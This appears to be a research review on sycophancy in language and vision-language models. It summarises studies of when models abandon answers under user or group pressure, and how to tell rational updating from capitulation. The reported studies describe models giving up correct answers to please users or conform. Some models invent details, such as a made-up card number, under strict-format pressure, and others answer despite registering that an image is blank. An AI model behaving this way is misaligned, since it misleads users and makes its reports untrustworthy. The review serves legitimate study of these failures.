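Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label a shift towards a word the model also writes as informational influence, and a shift towards a word it never wrote as closer to normative influence. They add that they don't claim a model feels social pressure. The second label doesn't fit their results very well. Normative influence should lead to some agreement even with answers that seem plainly wrong, as it apparently did in Asch's experiments, but the models almost never accepted a word with a distant meaning. The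 group's choice seems to have influenced them only when the word was acceptable anyway.

That also limits what the experiment shows about giving in. If "calm" and "composed" both fit the sentence, a model that switches between them hasn't made a mistake. This case is like the photograph of two doors.

### Removing the user's line

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, isolated the effect of the user's words more directly. In their method, SycoLens, they take a conversation in which a model has already answered a question, add one line from the user and ask for a final answer. They then run the same conversation with only that line deleted. The difference between the two flip rates is the effect of the line, excluding changes of answer that would have happened anyway.

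They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven frontier models. Most used 240 very short moral stories, and the model had to judge whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Each model first judged every story 21 times, which showed how settled its view was.

When the user was "fairly confident" of the opposite verdict, the effect averaged about 40 points larger on stories where at least 4 of the 21 judgements had differed from the majority than on stories where all 21 had agreed. The average covers ten models and excludes GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the study later. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 92 points on the ten stories it had judged least consistently, compared with 17.5 points on those it had judged consistently.

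Even 92 points isn't necessarily too much. If the model's confidence matched the split among its 21 judgements, it was at most 81% sure of its verdict on any of those ten stories, so an ideal observer would switch to the verdict of a user who was right more often than that. But it is hard to say how reliable anyone is on moral questions, and Huang and Zhang don't treat either verdict as correct.

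The user's opinion had a smaller effect on stories that models judged consistently, but most stories were of this kind, so these stories accounted for 53% to 61% of the total effect for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna, the three models that the opinion moved most. This supports part of what Guo and colleagues claimed, that the user's opinion leads some models to give up answers they seem sure of. These models may be less sure than they seem, however, since 21 identical judgements are compatible with a 13% chance of the other verdict.

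The control also shows how strongly models stick to their earlier answers. When the conversation contained a model's less common verdict, the model changed it only about 33% of the time without any comment from the user, although a fresh judgement would have differed from it 79% of the time. A previous answer seems to anchor a model, much as writing down an answer anchored Deutsch and Gerard's students.

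### Wording and answer format

The user's exact words can matter as much as the model's uncertainty. Huang and Zhang compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the answer, as in "I don't think your answer is right." There were only two possible verdicts, so rejecting one implied the other. An ideal observer would therefore have treated the two kinds of remark similarly, but the models did not. Across models, how much a model yielded to an opinion was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to a dispute. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points in response to the opinion and 5 in response to the dispute, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22.

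Yes-or-no questions add another complication. Huang and Zhang asked models both whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model should say "yes" to exactly one. Under pressure, models often became more inclined to say "no" to both. The largest such shift was 26 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a user who was certain of the opposite verdict.

After a user disputed a reading of 3, an experimenter who asked only "Is it a 3?" could therefore mistake a general drift towards "no" for deference. Asking "Is it an 8?" on half the trials would expose most of this drift, but some bias would remain if a model already answered one of the questions the same way every time.

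### Flips that correct a mistake

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic, because moral stories can't show whether a changed answer is an improvement. A small program starts with two counters, x and y, and in each round adds y to x or subtracts it, depending on whether x is even. The model must predict whether x will be above or below a given number after, say, 54 rounds. They tested six models this way.

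Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points when a user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 points when the user disputed the answer. This is probably because it checked its work. Without the user's comment, it wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies. Under most of the civil challenges, it did so in 70% to 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. The user prompted the check, but the model's evidence came from its own calculation, not from the user's reliability.

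Claude Haiku 4.5 did roughly the opposite when the user stated an opinion, giving up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. It usually changed its answer without showing any new calculation. In one example, it wrote that it would recalculate, then gave a new wrong value without showing any working. A flip rate alone would not distinguish such a change from a genuine correction.

Uncertainty alone doesn't determine how much a model yields, even within one model. GPT-5 mini yielded readily to opinions about moral stories it was unsure about, but barely moved on arithmetic questions it was equally unsure about, a difference of 61 points. Deferring more on moral questions than on arithmetic might be reasonable, but the user in these tests gave no evidence of being good at either.

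### Confidence as a buffer

To explain why confident models yield less, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, split each flip into two quantities. They gave 56 open models factual questions with two options, one true and one false. The first quantity is the model's margin for the truth before any pressure:

S₀ = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

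With two options, the margin S₀ is the log-odds of the true answer. The push is how far a remark from the user or someone else lowers that margin. A model flips when the push is larger than S₀, so the flip rate can rise on hard questions even if the push stays the same, as in the house-number example.

The researchers kept only questions on which the model initially favoured the true answer, then tried 13 kinds of pressure. When the user claimed to believe the false answer, the share of answers that flipped rose from 17% if he was very unsure to 47% if he was very sure. When an expert endorsed the false answer, 55% flipped. In the control prompts, the user described himself as, for example, a child or a professor but didn't endorse any answer. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped, so the models were evidently responding to the claim and not just to the presence of a user.

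Responding to a user's confidence is reasonable if users are more often right when they are more confident, but some of the other responses are harder to defend. One random person's endorsement flipped 46% of answers, while a majority's flipped only 21%. An offer of money for the false answer flipped 33%, although a bribe is no evidence that the answer is true.

De Marez and colleagues also examined post-training, which they call instruction tuning. On matched questions, it lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%, almost entirely by increasing the margin for the truth. Relative to the typical size of their margins, tuned models were not detectably harder to push. Above 7 billion parameters, tuned models were generally more robust than their raw versions, but some smaller ones were much less robust.

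Post-training also tends to make models overconfident, and De Marez and colleagues warn that a method that reduces overconfidence might make models easier to sway. That would be harmful when the user is wrong, as in all of the study's tests, but helpful when the user is right.

### Making the question harder

In all of these studies except the arithmetic one, the researchers only measured how unsure a model was, so the questions it was unsure about could have differed in other ways from those it was confident about. Experiments that make a question harder are a better test of whether uncertainty causes models to yield.

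Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used logic puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*. A puzzle might describe several neighbours and ask which pet the Dane owns. After the model answered, the user insisted on a wrong answer three times, in increasingly direct terms. For each wrong answer, a computer program calculated the smallest number of clues needed to rule it out. They wrote an easy and a hard question for each puzzle, with identical clues. Refuting the user took one clue on the easy question and between 4 and 16 on the hard one.

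All eight models adopted the user's answer more often on the hard questions, by 7 to 43 percentage points. The average adoption rate across models rose from 6.4% on questions that needed one clue to 48.0% on questions that needed 12 or 16. Since the puzzle stayed the same, this is good evidence that difficulty caused the increase. When the models only had to recall a fact, they gave it up just 1.3% of the time.

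The researchers then split the hard questions into solvable ones, which a model usually got right before the user said anything, and unsolvable ones, which it got right at most 20% of the time. Models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about solvable questions and 35.5% of those about unsolvable ones. Most of the yielding on hard questions therefore happened when the model couldn't reliably work out the answer itself.

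An ideal observer might yield more than 35.5% of the time, since a user doesn't have to be very reliable to do better than a model that is right at most 20% of the time. But some of the 35.5% may not be deference. A model that is guessing could pick the user's answer by chance, and there was no condition without a user's answer to measure how often that happens.

When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on these puzzles with reasoning set to maximum, both models stopped adopting the user's answer. Their adoption rates had been 19.2% and 12.5%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Luna also solved 98% of the hard questions before any pressure, up from 24%. This fits the view that the models had yielded because they couldn't check the user's claim. More reasoning might not help with a blurred photograph, because it can't recover detail that the image doesn't contain.

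Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, also varied the difficulty of their tasks. They used logic problems with three, five or seven objects, school and college science questions, and a version of Asch's line test with rows of equals signs instead of drawn lines. Twelve open models first answered alone. If a model was right, they gave it the question again with the answers of seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option.

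The models conformed 13.3% of the time on average, well below the rate for Asch's subjects. For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, measured by how badly the other eleven models did on them. Models tended to conform more on harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to 6.7%, but they still conformed most on the hard tasks.

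Conformity also depended on which group the other participants belonged to. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and the others to "Group Green", conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2%. When the others were also in Group Blue, it rose to 16.4%. The colours were arbitrary and gave no information about who was likely to be right, so the models weren't treating the answers purely as evidence. Most of these group effects were much smaller when the models reasoned before answering.

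### Models that hardly move

A few models rarely changed their answers, even when they were unsure. In the SycoLens tests, Claude Opus 5 showed no measurable response to the user's opinion or to a mild dispute, including on the moral stories where its own verdicts were split. GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of 24,000 answers, both after the user asked, "Are you sure?" When the researchers replayed its own less common verdicts, it gave up 16 of 1,100 under disputes and insults. Among the open models that Guo and colleagues tested, Olmo 3.1 32B came closest to this consistency. On some tasks it was uncertain about more questions than most of the others, but its average switch rate under uncertainty never exceeded 15%.

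These models would score very well on a test that counts every flip as sycophancy. But a model that never changes its answer, even when evenly split between two, defers too little if the user is more reliable than chance. It is hard to tell from moral stories whether Claude Opus 5 deferred too little, because the user gave no reasons and may have had no special insight. GPT-6 Astra also reasoned before answering, and may have had better grounds for its verdicts than their variation suggests.

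A model that holds steady on one kind of question may also not do so on another. Claude Opus 5.5, a later version of Claude Opus 5, moved the least of any model in the experiment with missing words, but it still shifted 33 points towards a group's choice when that choice was a word it sometimes used itself.

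## Do models defer more when an image is unclear?

Vision-language models rely less on an image as it becomes less clear, and more on any text that comes with it. We don't yet know whether they also side more often with a user who disputes their reading of it. No published experiment seems to have varied the clarity of an image in steps and had a user make a claim at each step. The closest experiments replace the user with a written passage, a retrieved document or a group of other participants.

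Images suit this question better than text does. An experimenter can blur a photograph of a 3, shrink it, add noise or lower its contrast without changing the right answer, but making a text question harder usually means asking a different one.

Vision is also still a weak point for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On questions like these, a user can often see what the model has missed, so the model has good reason to be open to correction.

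### Confidence in a degraded image

To defer sensibly, a model has to detect when an image has become less clear. The three older models that Borszukovszki and colleagues tested did this poorly. On 29 tricky questions, the gap between the models' confidence and accuracy grew as the photographs became more damaged. In one example, GPT-4V answered with 95% confidence that a sheep had a tag on its ear, but after some noise was added to the photograph, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

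In one study, models sometimes declined to answer questions about a badly damaged photograph, which is better than guessing confidently. They recognised heavy blur more readily than noise, and occasionally mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting. GPT-4V refused most often on blurred photographs and was also the best calibrated of the three models. When the researchers asked for a range that was 95% certain to contain the number of objects in a picture, most of the ranges did not include the correct number. The study used only 78 questions, and newer models may do better.

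Blurring an image changes the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, which most of the experiments below measure. It has little effect on the confidence these models state. If stated confidence determined deference, they would defend their reading of a blurred image about as firmly as their reading of a sharp one. But because the probabilities change, a model might say it is 95% sure and still defer easily to a user who disagrees.

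### An image against the model's expectations

Even with no other party involved, a model can rely on what it expects to see as well as on the image. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used images that contradict these expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. For each model, they kept only the images for which it gave the expected answer when shown no image. With undamaged images, eleven open models answered according to the image 64% to 82% of the time.

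The researchers then blurred the images or added noise in graded doses, and described the results with a sum:

log-odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the expectation) + c

Both a and b were reliably above zero in ten of the eleven models. In the tests that degraded images at a fixed input size, the strongest blur made answers follow the image 20 to 48 percentage points less often, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Letting the effect of blur depend on the expectation did not improve the predictions. Clarity also affected the answers of three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. However, clarity and expectation together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in whether answers followed the image or the expectation, because individual images differed so much in other ways.

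Many models shrink an image before processing it, which removes most of a mild blur. In this study, blurring the full-size image had almost no effect on three models with small fixed input sizes, but the same amounts of blur had a clear effect when the researchers shrank the image first. Experimenters who test deference without shrinking the image first could wrongly conclude that clarity doesn't matter.

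The damage also has to affect the disputed detail to make much difference. Turning the eagle grey makes a model less likely to rely on the image, but greying an equal area elsewhere has little effect. A photograph of a house can therefore be sharp almost everywhere and still be unclear for this purpose if the house number is blurred.

### An image against a written passage

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested four small open models on images paired with conflicting text. For example, a model might be given a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one, then asked what colour the sky is. The researchers used six levels of image blur and six levels of random word replacement in the passages, and tested every combination on 2,765 examples.

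The models favoured the passage's answer more when the image was blurred, and the image's answer more when the passage was garbled. The shift was gradual for photographs, but with scanned documents the mildest blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from favouring the image to favouring the passage. Blur makes a document's fine print unreadable sooner than it hides large features of a photograph, such as the colour of the sky.

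To explain these shifts, the researchers measured how strongly each source moved a model on its own and then combined the measurements:

log-odds of the passage's answer = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here e_T is the evidence from the text alone, e_V is the evidence from the image alone (negative when it favours the image's answer), and π₀ is the model's preference when it has neither. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for a given model and set of questions. Suppose a model has no initial preference and weights the image at 1 and the text at 0.6. If the text evidence is 3 and the sharp image's evidence is −4, the total is −2.2, and the model follows the image. If blur changes the image's evidence to −1, the total becomes 0.8, and the model follows the text.

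Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the cases where both were. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source is more convincing did much worse. The weights stayed almost the same when the researchers blacked out parts of the image instead of blurring it.

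Letting the text's weight vary with the strength of the image improved the fit by at most 0.1 percentage points. So blur made these models side with the text more often because the image supplied less evidence, while the text's weight stayed the same. That fixed weight is appropriate when the user lives in the house, but too high when the user sees only the same blurred photograph. The passages weren't presented as coming from someone looking at the image, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would give the text less weight in that case.

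The weights also show why it is risky to infer a bias toward text from how often a model follows it. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only 56% to 68% of the weight they gave images. They could still choose the text's answer because a passage states its answer outright, while a model has to work out what an image shows. With undamaged inputs, the evidence from text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from images.

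Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, ran a similar test with false documents like those a search tool might retrieve. They measured a model's response to the image alone, the document alone (with a blank grey image), and both together at three levels of blur. An ideal observer that treats the sources as independent would give each a weight of 1. The last column below shows how often a model that had answered correctly with a true document adopted the false document's answer.

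| Model | Weight of image | Weight of document | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.90 | 0.61 | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 48% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.63 | 0.78 | 62% |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 71% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested on a smaller set of questions, gave up 34% of its correct answers. But a model can give up a correct answer without following the document. The researchers paired each image with one that reversed the conflict. If one showed a cat and came with a document about a dog, the other showed a dog and came with a document about a cat. In 28% to 41% of these pairs, the model named the same thing both times. Answering "dog" both times doesn't consistently follow either the image or the document, but it would look like deference in a test that used only the first image.

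Neither of these studies shows how much weight the text should get, because both compare a model with its own response to the text alone. Suppose a document alone makes a model 99% sure of an answer (log-odds of 4.6), but documents of this kind are right only 80% of the time (log-odds of 1.39). A model that gives the document a weight of 1 passes the test, even though it gives the document more than three times as much influence on its log-odds as it should.

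In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested six vision-language models on conflicts between image and text. The models gave more weight to the more reliable source, but when reliability changed, their weights shifted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer's would, and many answers simply copied the text. This is compatible with the fixed weights that Barua and colleagues found, because those weights apply to evidence that blur has already weakened, while Xie and Alanwar measure each source's final influence.

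### A wrong majority and a harder image

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) is the closest existing test of deference to other viewers. It adapted Asch's experiment to twelve open vision-language models. In the main task, a model saw three coloured squares and had to say whether A or B matched the middle one. The prompt added that other participants had already answered and listed up to ten of their replies, all wrong. The researchers made the task harder by bringing the wrong colour closer to the right one, in ten steps with 50 images each.

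Models conformed more as the colours became more alike. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97, and the pattern held across models and in similar tasks with lines and dots. The images stayed sharp throughout, so these tasks tested the effect of harder comparisons rather than blur. Blur should weaken the evidence in much the same way, though, because it also makes the two answers harder to tell apart from the picture.

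Bellina and colleagues used only images that a model answered perfectly without the group, so ordinary errors can't be mistaken for conformity, as they could in Baron and colleagues' hard task.

The researchers also conclude that a model's confidence has no consistent effect on conformity, but they measured confidence poorly. Their result would be surprising, since language models yield more on text questions they are unsure about. They used the logit of the correct answer, the raw score a model computes before turning scores into probabilities, but confidence depends on the gap between the two answers' scores. A model that scores the correct answer 20 and the other 10 is far surer than one that scores them 25 and 24, although its score for the correct answer is lower. Selecting only images with perfect answers also hides differences in confidence, since probabilities of 99.99% and 99.9999%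 both look perfect but are 9.2 and 13.8 in log-odds. The models may have had smaller gaps between the two scores on the harder images.

Following the group may have been reasonable given the information the model had. If ten participants are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, their unanimous answer shifts the log-odds by 8.5, enough to overturn an opposing reading held with 99.9% confidence. But a comparison that is hard for the model is probably hard for the participants too. If their accuracy falls to 60%, the shift is only 4.1. Bellina and colleagues didn't tell the models how accurate the participants were, so we can't say how much conformity was too much.

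Some of the other results look like sensible weighing of evidence. For example, the group had almost no influence when half of its replies were right, as one would expect if opposing replies cancel out. Models also conformed more to scientists, judges and police officers than to children, which is harder to justify because a child can probably match two colours about as well as a judge.

Other results look more like normative influence. Most of the models conformed more when the prompt said the other participants would see their answers than when it said the answers would stay private. This comparison used a single pool of images instead of the ten levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show whether harder images make models more open to evidence, as in informational influence, or just less resistant to pressure.

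### When the user makes the claim

Several studies have a user dispute what an image shows but don't vary how clear the image is. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs that invite stereotypes. For each question that a model answered correctly on its own, a user proposed a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered. The table shows how often the model's final answer changed to the user's, averaged over five ways of making the claim.

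| Model | Claim made with the question | Claim made after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |

Answering first made Grok 4.2 much less likely to defer, as it did with Deutsch and Gerard's students, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more likely to defer.

When the user's claim was in the same message as the question, models accepted the wrong answer 58% of the time on average if the user simply stated it, but only 24% of the time if he stressed how sure he was. This is the reverse of what De Marez and colleagues found with text, and it is hard to justify if confident users are more often right. Perhaps models treat a bare statement next to a question as part of the problem, whereas "I'm certain that" marks it as somebody's opinion.

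The pathology images produced the most extreme results. When the user spoke second, the most affected model reworked its reasoning towards the user's claim in 96% of cases, according to a panel of AI judges. This may be partly because the models were unsure of their answers. The wrong answer to each question was the opposite of the right one, so a model that couldn't read the image would guess correctly half the time, and those guesses would enter the test as correct answers. A model that had guessed should listen to a pathologist. Islam and colleagues didn't measure how sure the models were, so this explanation is speculative.

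Models may also be more sycophantic about images than about text, as Pi and colleagues (2025) found in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*. Simple fine-tuning made the models resist misleading users, but also users who were correcting a real mistake. According to Islam and colleagues, models tested on MM-SY, an earlier benchmark of sycophancy in vision-language models, changed correct answers under pressure and ignored the visual evidence. Other researchers found that medical fine-tuning can make a model change its answers more often.

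In the most extreme case, the image doesn't contain the answer. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) generated 600 pictures with a key detail missing or illegible, such as a clock without hands, and asked three small open models about that detail. They used five levels of pressure, from a neutral question to a hostile demand that forbade refusal. The requests gave no evidence about the picture, so a model that invented an answer was responding only to pressure.

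The models did not always invent more under stronger pressure. In one example with an unreadable access card, the model at first responds that it can't read the text. By the fourth level, which requires a rigid format, it gives a complete, made-up card number. At the openly hostile fifth level, it refuses. All three models invented less at some of the higher levels, though not all of them still did so under the most coercive demand. Hong and colleagues think safety training teaches models to recognise hostility better than it teaches them to resist a strict format that doesn't allow "I can't tell" as an answer.

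The main comparison remains untested. If a user's claim affects models the way the passages did in Barua and colleagues' experiments, models will side with users more often as an image gets blurrier. A further condition, in which the model is told that the user sees only the same photograph, would show whether it then gives the claim less weight.

### Do models hide what they see?

When a model repeats a user's mistake about an image, it may have detected the conflict and left it out of its answer, or it may never have detected it. The remedy depends on which happened. Training for honesty might help in the first case, but it can't make a model report a conflict it didn't detect.

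One result on this question turned out to be largely an error. In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced images with black rectangles and asked nine open models 1,000 questions each. They checked whether the black image made statements such as "The image is completely black" more probable, whether it changed the probabilities of the model's answer, and whether the model refused or answered anyway. They call it "visual sycophancy" when the black image has both effects and the model still makes up an answer.

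Earlier versions of the paper reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of cases. The current version reports it in 28.1%, and Hong and Quan have withdrawn their claims that it dominates and that refusal has disappeared. The old method counted a model as sycophantic if its own response was more probable than a stock refusal. But a model's own response is almost always more probable than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when that response is a refusal, so the method mislabelled 4,299 refusals as sycophantic. It counted Qwen3-VL-32B as sycophantic in 98.9% of cases, although the model had made up an answer in only 1.1%.

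The corrected figure still shows a problem in some models. Pixtral-12B registered the black image and answered anyway in 72% of cases, compared with 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Human annotators checked 25 of these responses and found that 20 gave no hint that the image was blank. But no user pressured the models in this experiment, and noticing that an image is entirely black is much easier than noticing that a blurred 3 isn't an 8. Hong and Quan say only that the models register the missing image, not that they use this information when choosing an answer.

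Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, tested for concealment more directly. They gave four models chest X-rays paired with reports that didn't match, such as a normal X-ray with a report of disease. Each model had to say whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. No model answered "contradicts" in any of the mismatched conditions.

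The researchers then tested whether the models detected the mismatch without reporting it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. It reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.65. In one model, InternVL2-8B, they also pushed the activations in the direction that separated mismatched from matched pairs. "Inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%, but the model still never answered "contradicts", as it might have if it had detected a contradiction without reporting it. When they removed the "inconclusive" option, the model answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports and for none of the other mismatches, compared with 1.3% of the matched pairs. Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models are uncertain and aren't concealing anything.

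The evidence that the model internally represents the conflict is weaker than the researchers suggest. The study had 257 normal X-rays and 481 abnormal ones, and each seems to have appeared once with its own report and once with a report of the opposite kind. If so, 65% of the mismatched pairs contained a normal report, compared with 35% of the matched pairs. A probe that ignored the X-ray and only recognised normal reports would have an AUROC of 0.65, about what the researchers found. They leave a text-only test for future work. Until someone runs it, the probe may not be detecting the conflict, and pushing activations in its direction may not test concealment.

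The models may also just be poor at reading X-rays. The largest had 13 billion parameters, all four are several generations old, and the smaller LLaVA model gave an invalid answer to most of the mismatched pairs. InternVL2-8B answered "supports" for 79% to 99% of the mismatched pairs even when "inconclusive" was an option, so removing that option was unlikely to change much. The false claim also came from a retrieved report, and a model might respond differently to a user.

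Two other results suggest that models can sometimes read an image correctly and still abandon that reading. Islam and colleagues studied cases where a model had adopted a user's wrong answer about a mathematical figure. They restored the reasoning the model had written before the user's claim and let it answer again. It returned to the right answer 79% of the time. This shows that the final answer depends on the written reasoning, and that the user's claim had changed that reasoning. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, and the restored reasoning may have made the right answer so clear that the model only had to copy it.

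Basavaraj and Chandel made a simpler comparison by asking each question again without the document. When the document was false and the two answers differed, using the image-only answer raised accuracy by 19 to 44 percentage points. So the models could read many of the images correctly but answered differently when given the false document, although we can't tell whether they detected the conflict. When the image was heavily blurred and the document was correct, using the image-only answer lowered accuracy by 47 to 53 points.

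## How can calibration data tell updating from capitulation?

To tell rational updating from capitulation, an experimenter needs to measure the model's confidence before the user spoke, the user's reliability, and the model's confidence afterwards for each dispute. The first two determine how confident an ideal observer would be after hearing the user, which the experimenter can compare with the model's final confidence.

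Suppose a model is 90% sure that a digit is a 3, and a user who is right 70% of the time says it is an 8. The model's confidence in 3 should fall to 79%, so it should keep its answer. If it were only 60% sure, its confidence should fall to 39%, so it should switch. Switching is capitulation for the model that was 90% sure, but rational updating for one that was 60% sure. Measuring confidence can also reveal capitulation when the answer doesn't change. A model that drops from 90% to 55% still answers 3, but it has moved more than twice as far in log-odds as it should have.

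### Getting the three numbers

The initial confidence has to come from a run in which no user makes a claim. An experimenter with access to the model's token probabilities can compare those for "3" and "8", but they are often overconfident and need calibrating first. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of questions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that the best constant for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, was 3.3, which turns a raw probability of 99.9% into 89%. Without this scaling, every shift in log-odds would look 3.3 times as large, so a model that gave a claim exactly the right weight would appear to capitulate badly.

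Asking the model how sure it is would be easier but riskier. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence depends more on how committed it is to an answer than on whether the answer is right. A dispute may well change that commitment without changing the model's evidence.

The experimenter can state the user's reliability, r, in the prompt, calculate it from a record of how often such users were right, or ask the model to estimate it. If the prompt gives r as 70% and the model responds as if it were 90%, the model has given the user's claim too much weight. If the prompt doesn't give r, the same response could come from a sound calculation based on a wrong guess about the user's reliability.

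The final confidence also needs a control, because a second turn can change a model's probabilities even if the user adds nothing. Kim and Kang's work, described earlier, showed that token probabilities depend strongly on the preceding text.

### A regression test

With many disputes, a regression can summarise how a model combines its own reading with the user's claim:

L₁ = a × L₀ + b × s × ln(r/(1 − r)) + c × s

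Here L₀ and L₁ are the log-odds of "8" before and after the claim, and s is +1 if the user says "8" and −1 if he says "3". The model weights its own reading by a and the user's reliability by b, and c is a constant shift towards the user's answer. An ideal observer has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.

The experiment has to vary r, because otherwise b and c can't be separated. Suppose every user is right 70% of the time. The ideal model, with b = 1 and c = 0, moves by 0.85 towards each claim. A model with b = 0 and c = 0.85 ignores reliability but moves by the same amount. If users were instead right 50% or 95% of the time, the ideal model would move by 0 or 2.94, while the other would still move by 0.85.

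Economists use regressions of this kind to study how people update their beliefs, following a 1980 model by David Grether. In one such study, *Belief Bias Identification* (2024), people gave their prior beliefs a weight of 0.68 and new evidence a weight of 2.20, so they relied too little on the former and too much on the latter. By contrast, *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that 46 participants gave advice too little weight, even when the adviser was more competent than they were. *CogBench* (2024) applied the same regression to language models, using a puzzle about which urn a ball came from. The regression included an intercept, which would also be useful with disputed digits because a model may be biased toward "8" over "3" whatever the user says.

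Errors in measuring L₀ pull the estimate of a below 1. If these errors have a quarter of the variance of the true values, a perfect updater will appear to have a = 0.8, as if it undervalued its own reading. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), a study of people, corrects for this with an instrument, a second variable that is related to the prior but doesn't share its measurement errors. For a model, a separate measurement of L₀ with a reworded question might work as the instrument.

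The coefficients also don't show why a model gives a claim too much weight. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to diagnose fictitious patients from a symptom and up to three colleagues' diagnoses. Each piece of information was right 66.7% of the time, whether it came from a human or an AI. The researchers interpreted any extra weight on an equally accurate source as normative influence, and found less of it in teams that included AI than in human-only teams. But participants could also have given the AI less weight because they doubted it was that accurate.

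Researchers have tried two simpler tests on language models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measured the correlation between models' updates and the updates Bayes' rule requires, and found that it was higher in larger and more capable models. But a correlation can't detect capitulation, because a model whose updates were always three times too large would still have a correlation of 1.

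*Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's prior belief predicts how its belief will change, which it shouldn't for an ideal observer. If an ideal observer is 80% sure of a 3 and is about to hear from a user who is right 70% of the time, the user has a 62% chance of agreeing, which would raise the observer's confidence to 90%, and a 38% chance of disagreeing, which would lower it to 63%. The weighted average is 80%, the same as the observer's initial confidence. A model that gave the user's claim 2.6 times the proper weight would average 72%. The test doesn't require the experimenter to know r, but it does require users who sometimes agree and who are right as often as an ideal observer would expect.

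### An adviser of stated accuracy

Kumaran and colleagues came closest to running the full procedure, although they used text questions and attributed the advice to another language model instead of a user. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and recorded its confidence. In a second prompt, they told it that another language model, trained on the same dataset, had chosen the same answer or the opposite one, and that this adviser was right on a stated percentage of questions, from 50% to 100%. In a control condition, they withheld the adviser's answer. Because they had invented the adviser, they could pair any answer with any level of accuracy.

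In half the conditions, the second prompt showed Gemma its own first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. Because a model has access only to what is in its prompt, the researchers could record Gemma's first answer and then test the model as if it had never answered. They couldn't do this with a person, who would remember the answer. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, Gemma's average final confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, so the second turn itself didn't distort its confidence.

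When the answer was hidden, opposing advice influenced Gemma far too much. Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time, and its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as an ideal observer's would have. Supporting advice raised its confidence by only 1.1 times the ideal amount. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37% and reverse the model's answer.

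These ratios use probabilities, which exaggerate the difference between opposing and supporting advice because a model that is 80% sure can become at most 20 points more confident. In this example, a model that overweighted both kinds of advice equally in log-odds would have a ratio of about 1.6 for supporting advice. That is well above 1.1, so the scale explains only part of the difference.

The researchers also found the confidence level at which Gemma switched answers half the time after opposing advice. An ideal observer would switch whenever its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy.

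| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

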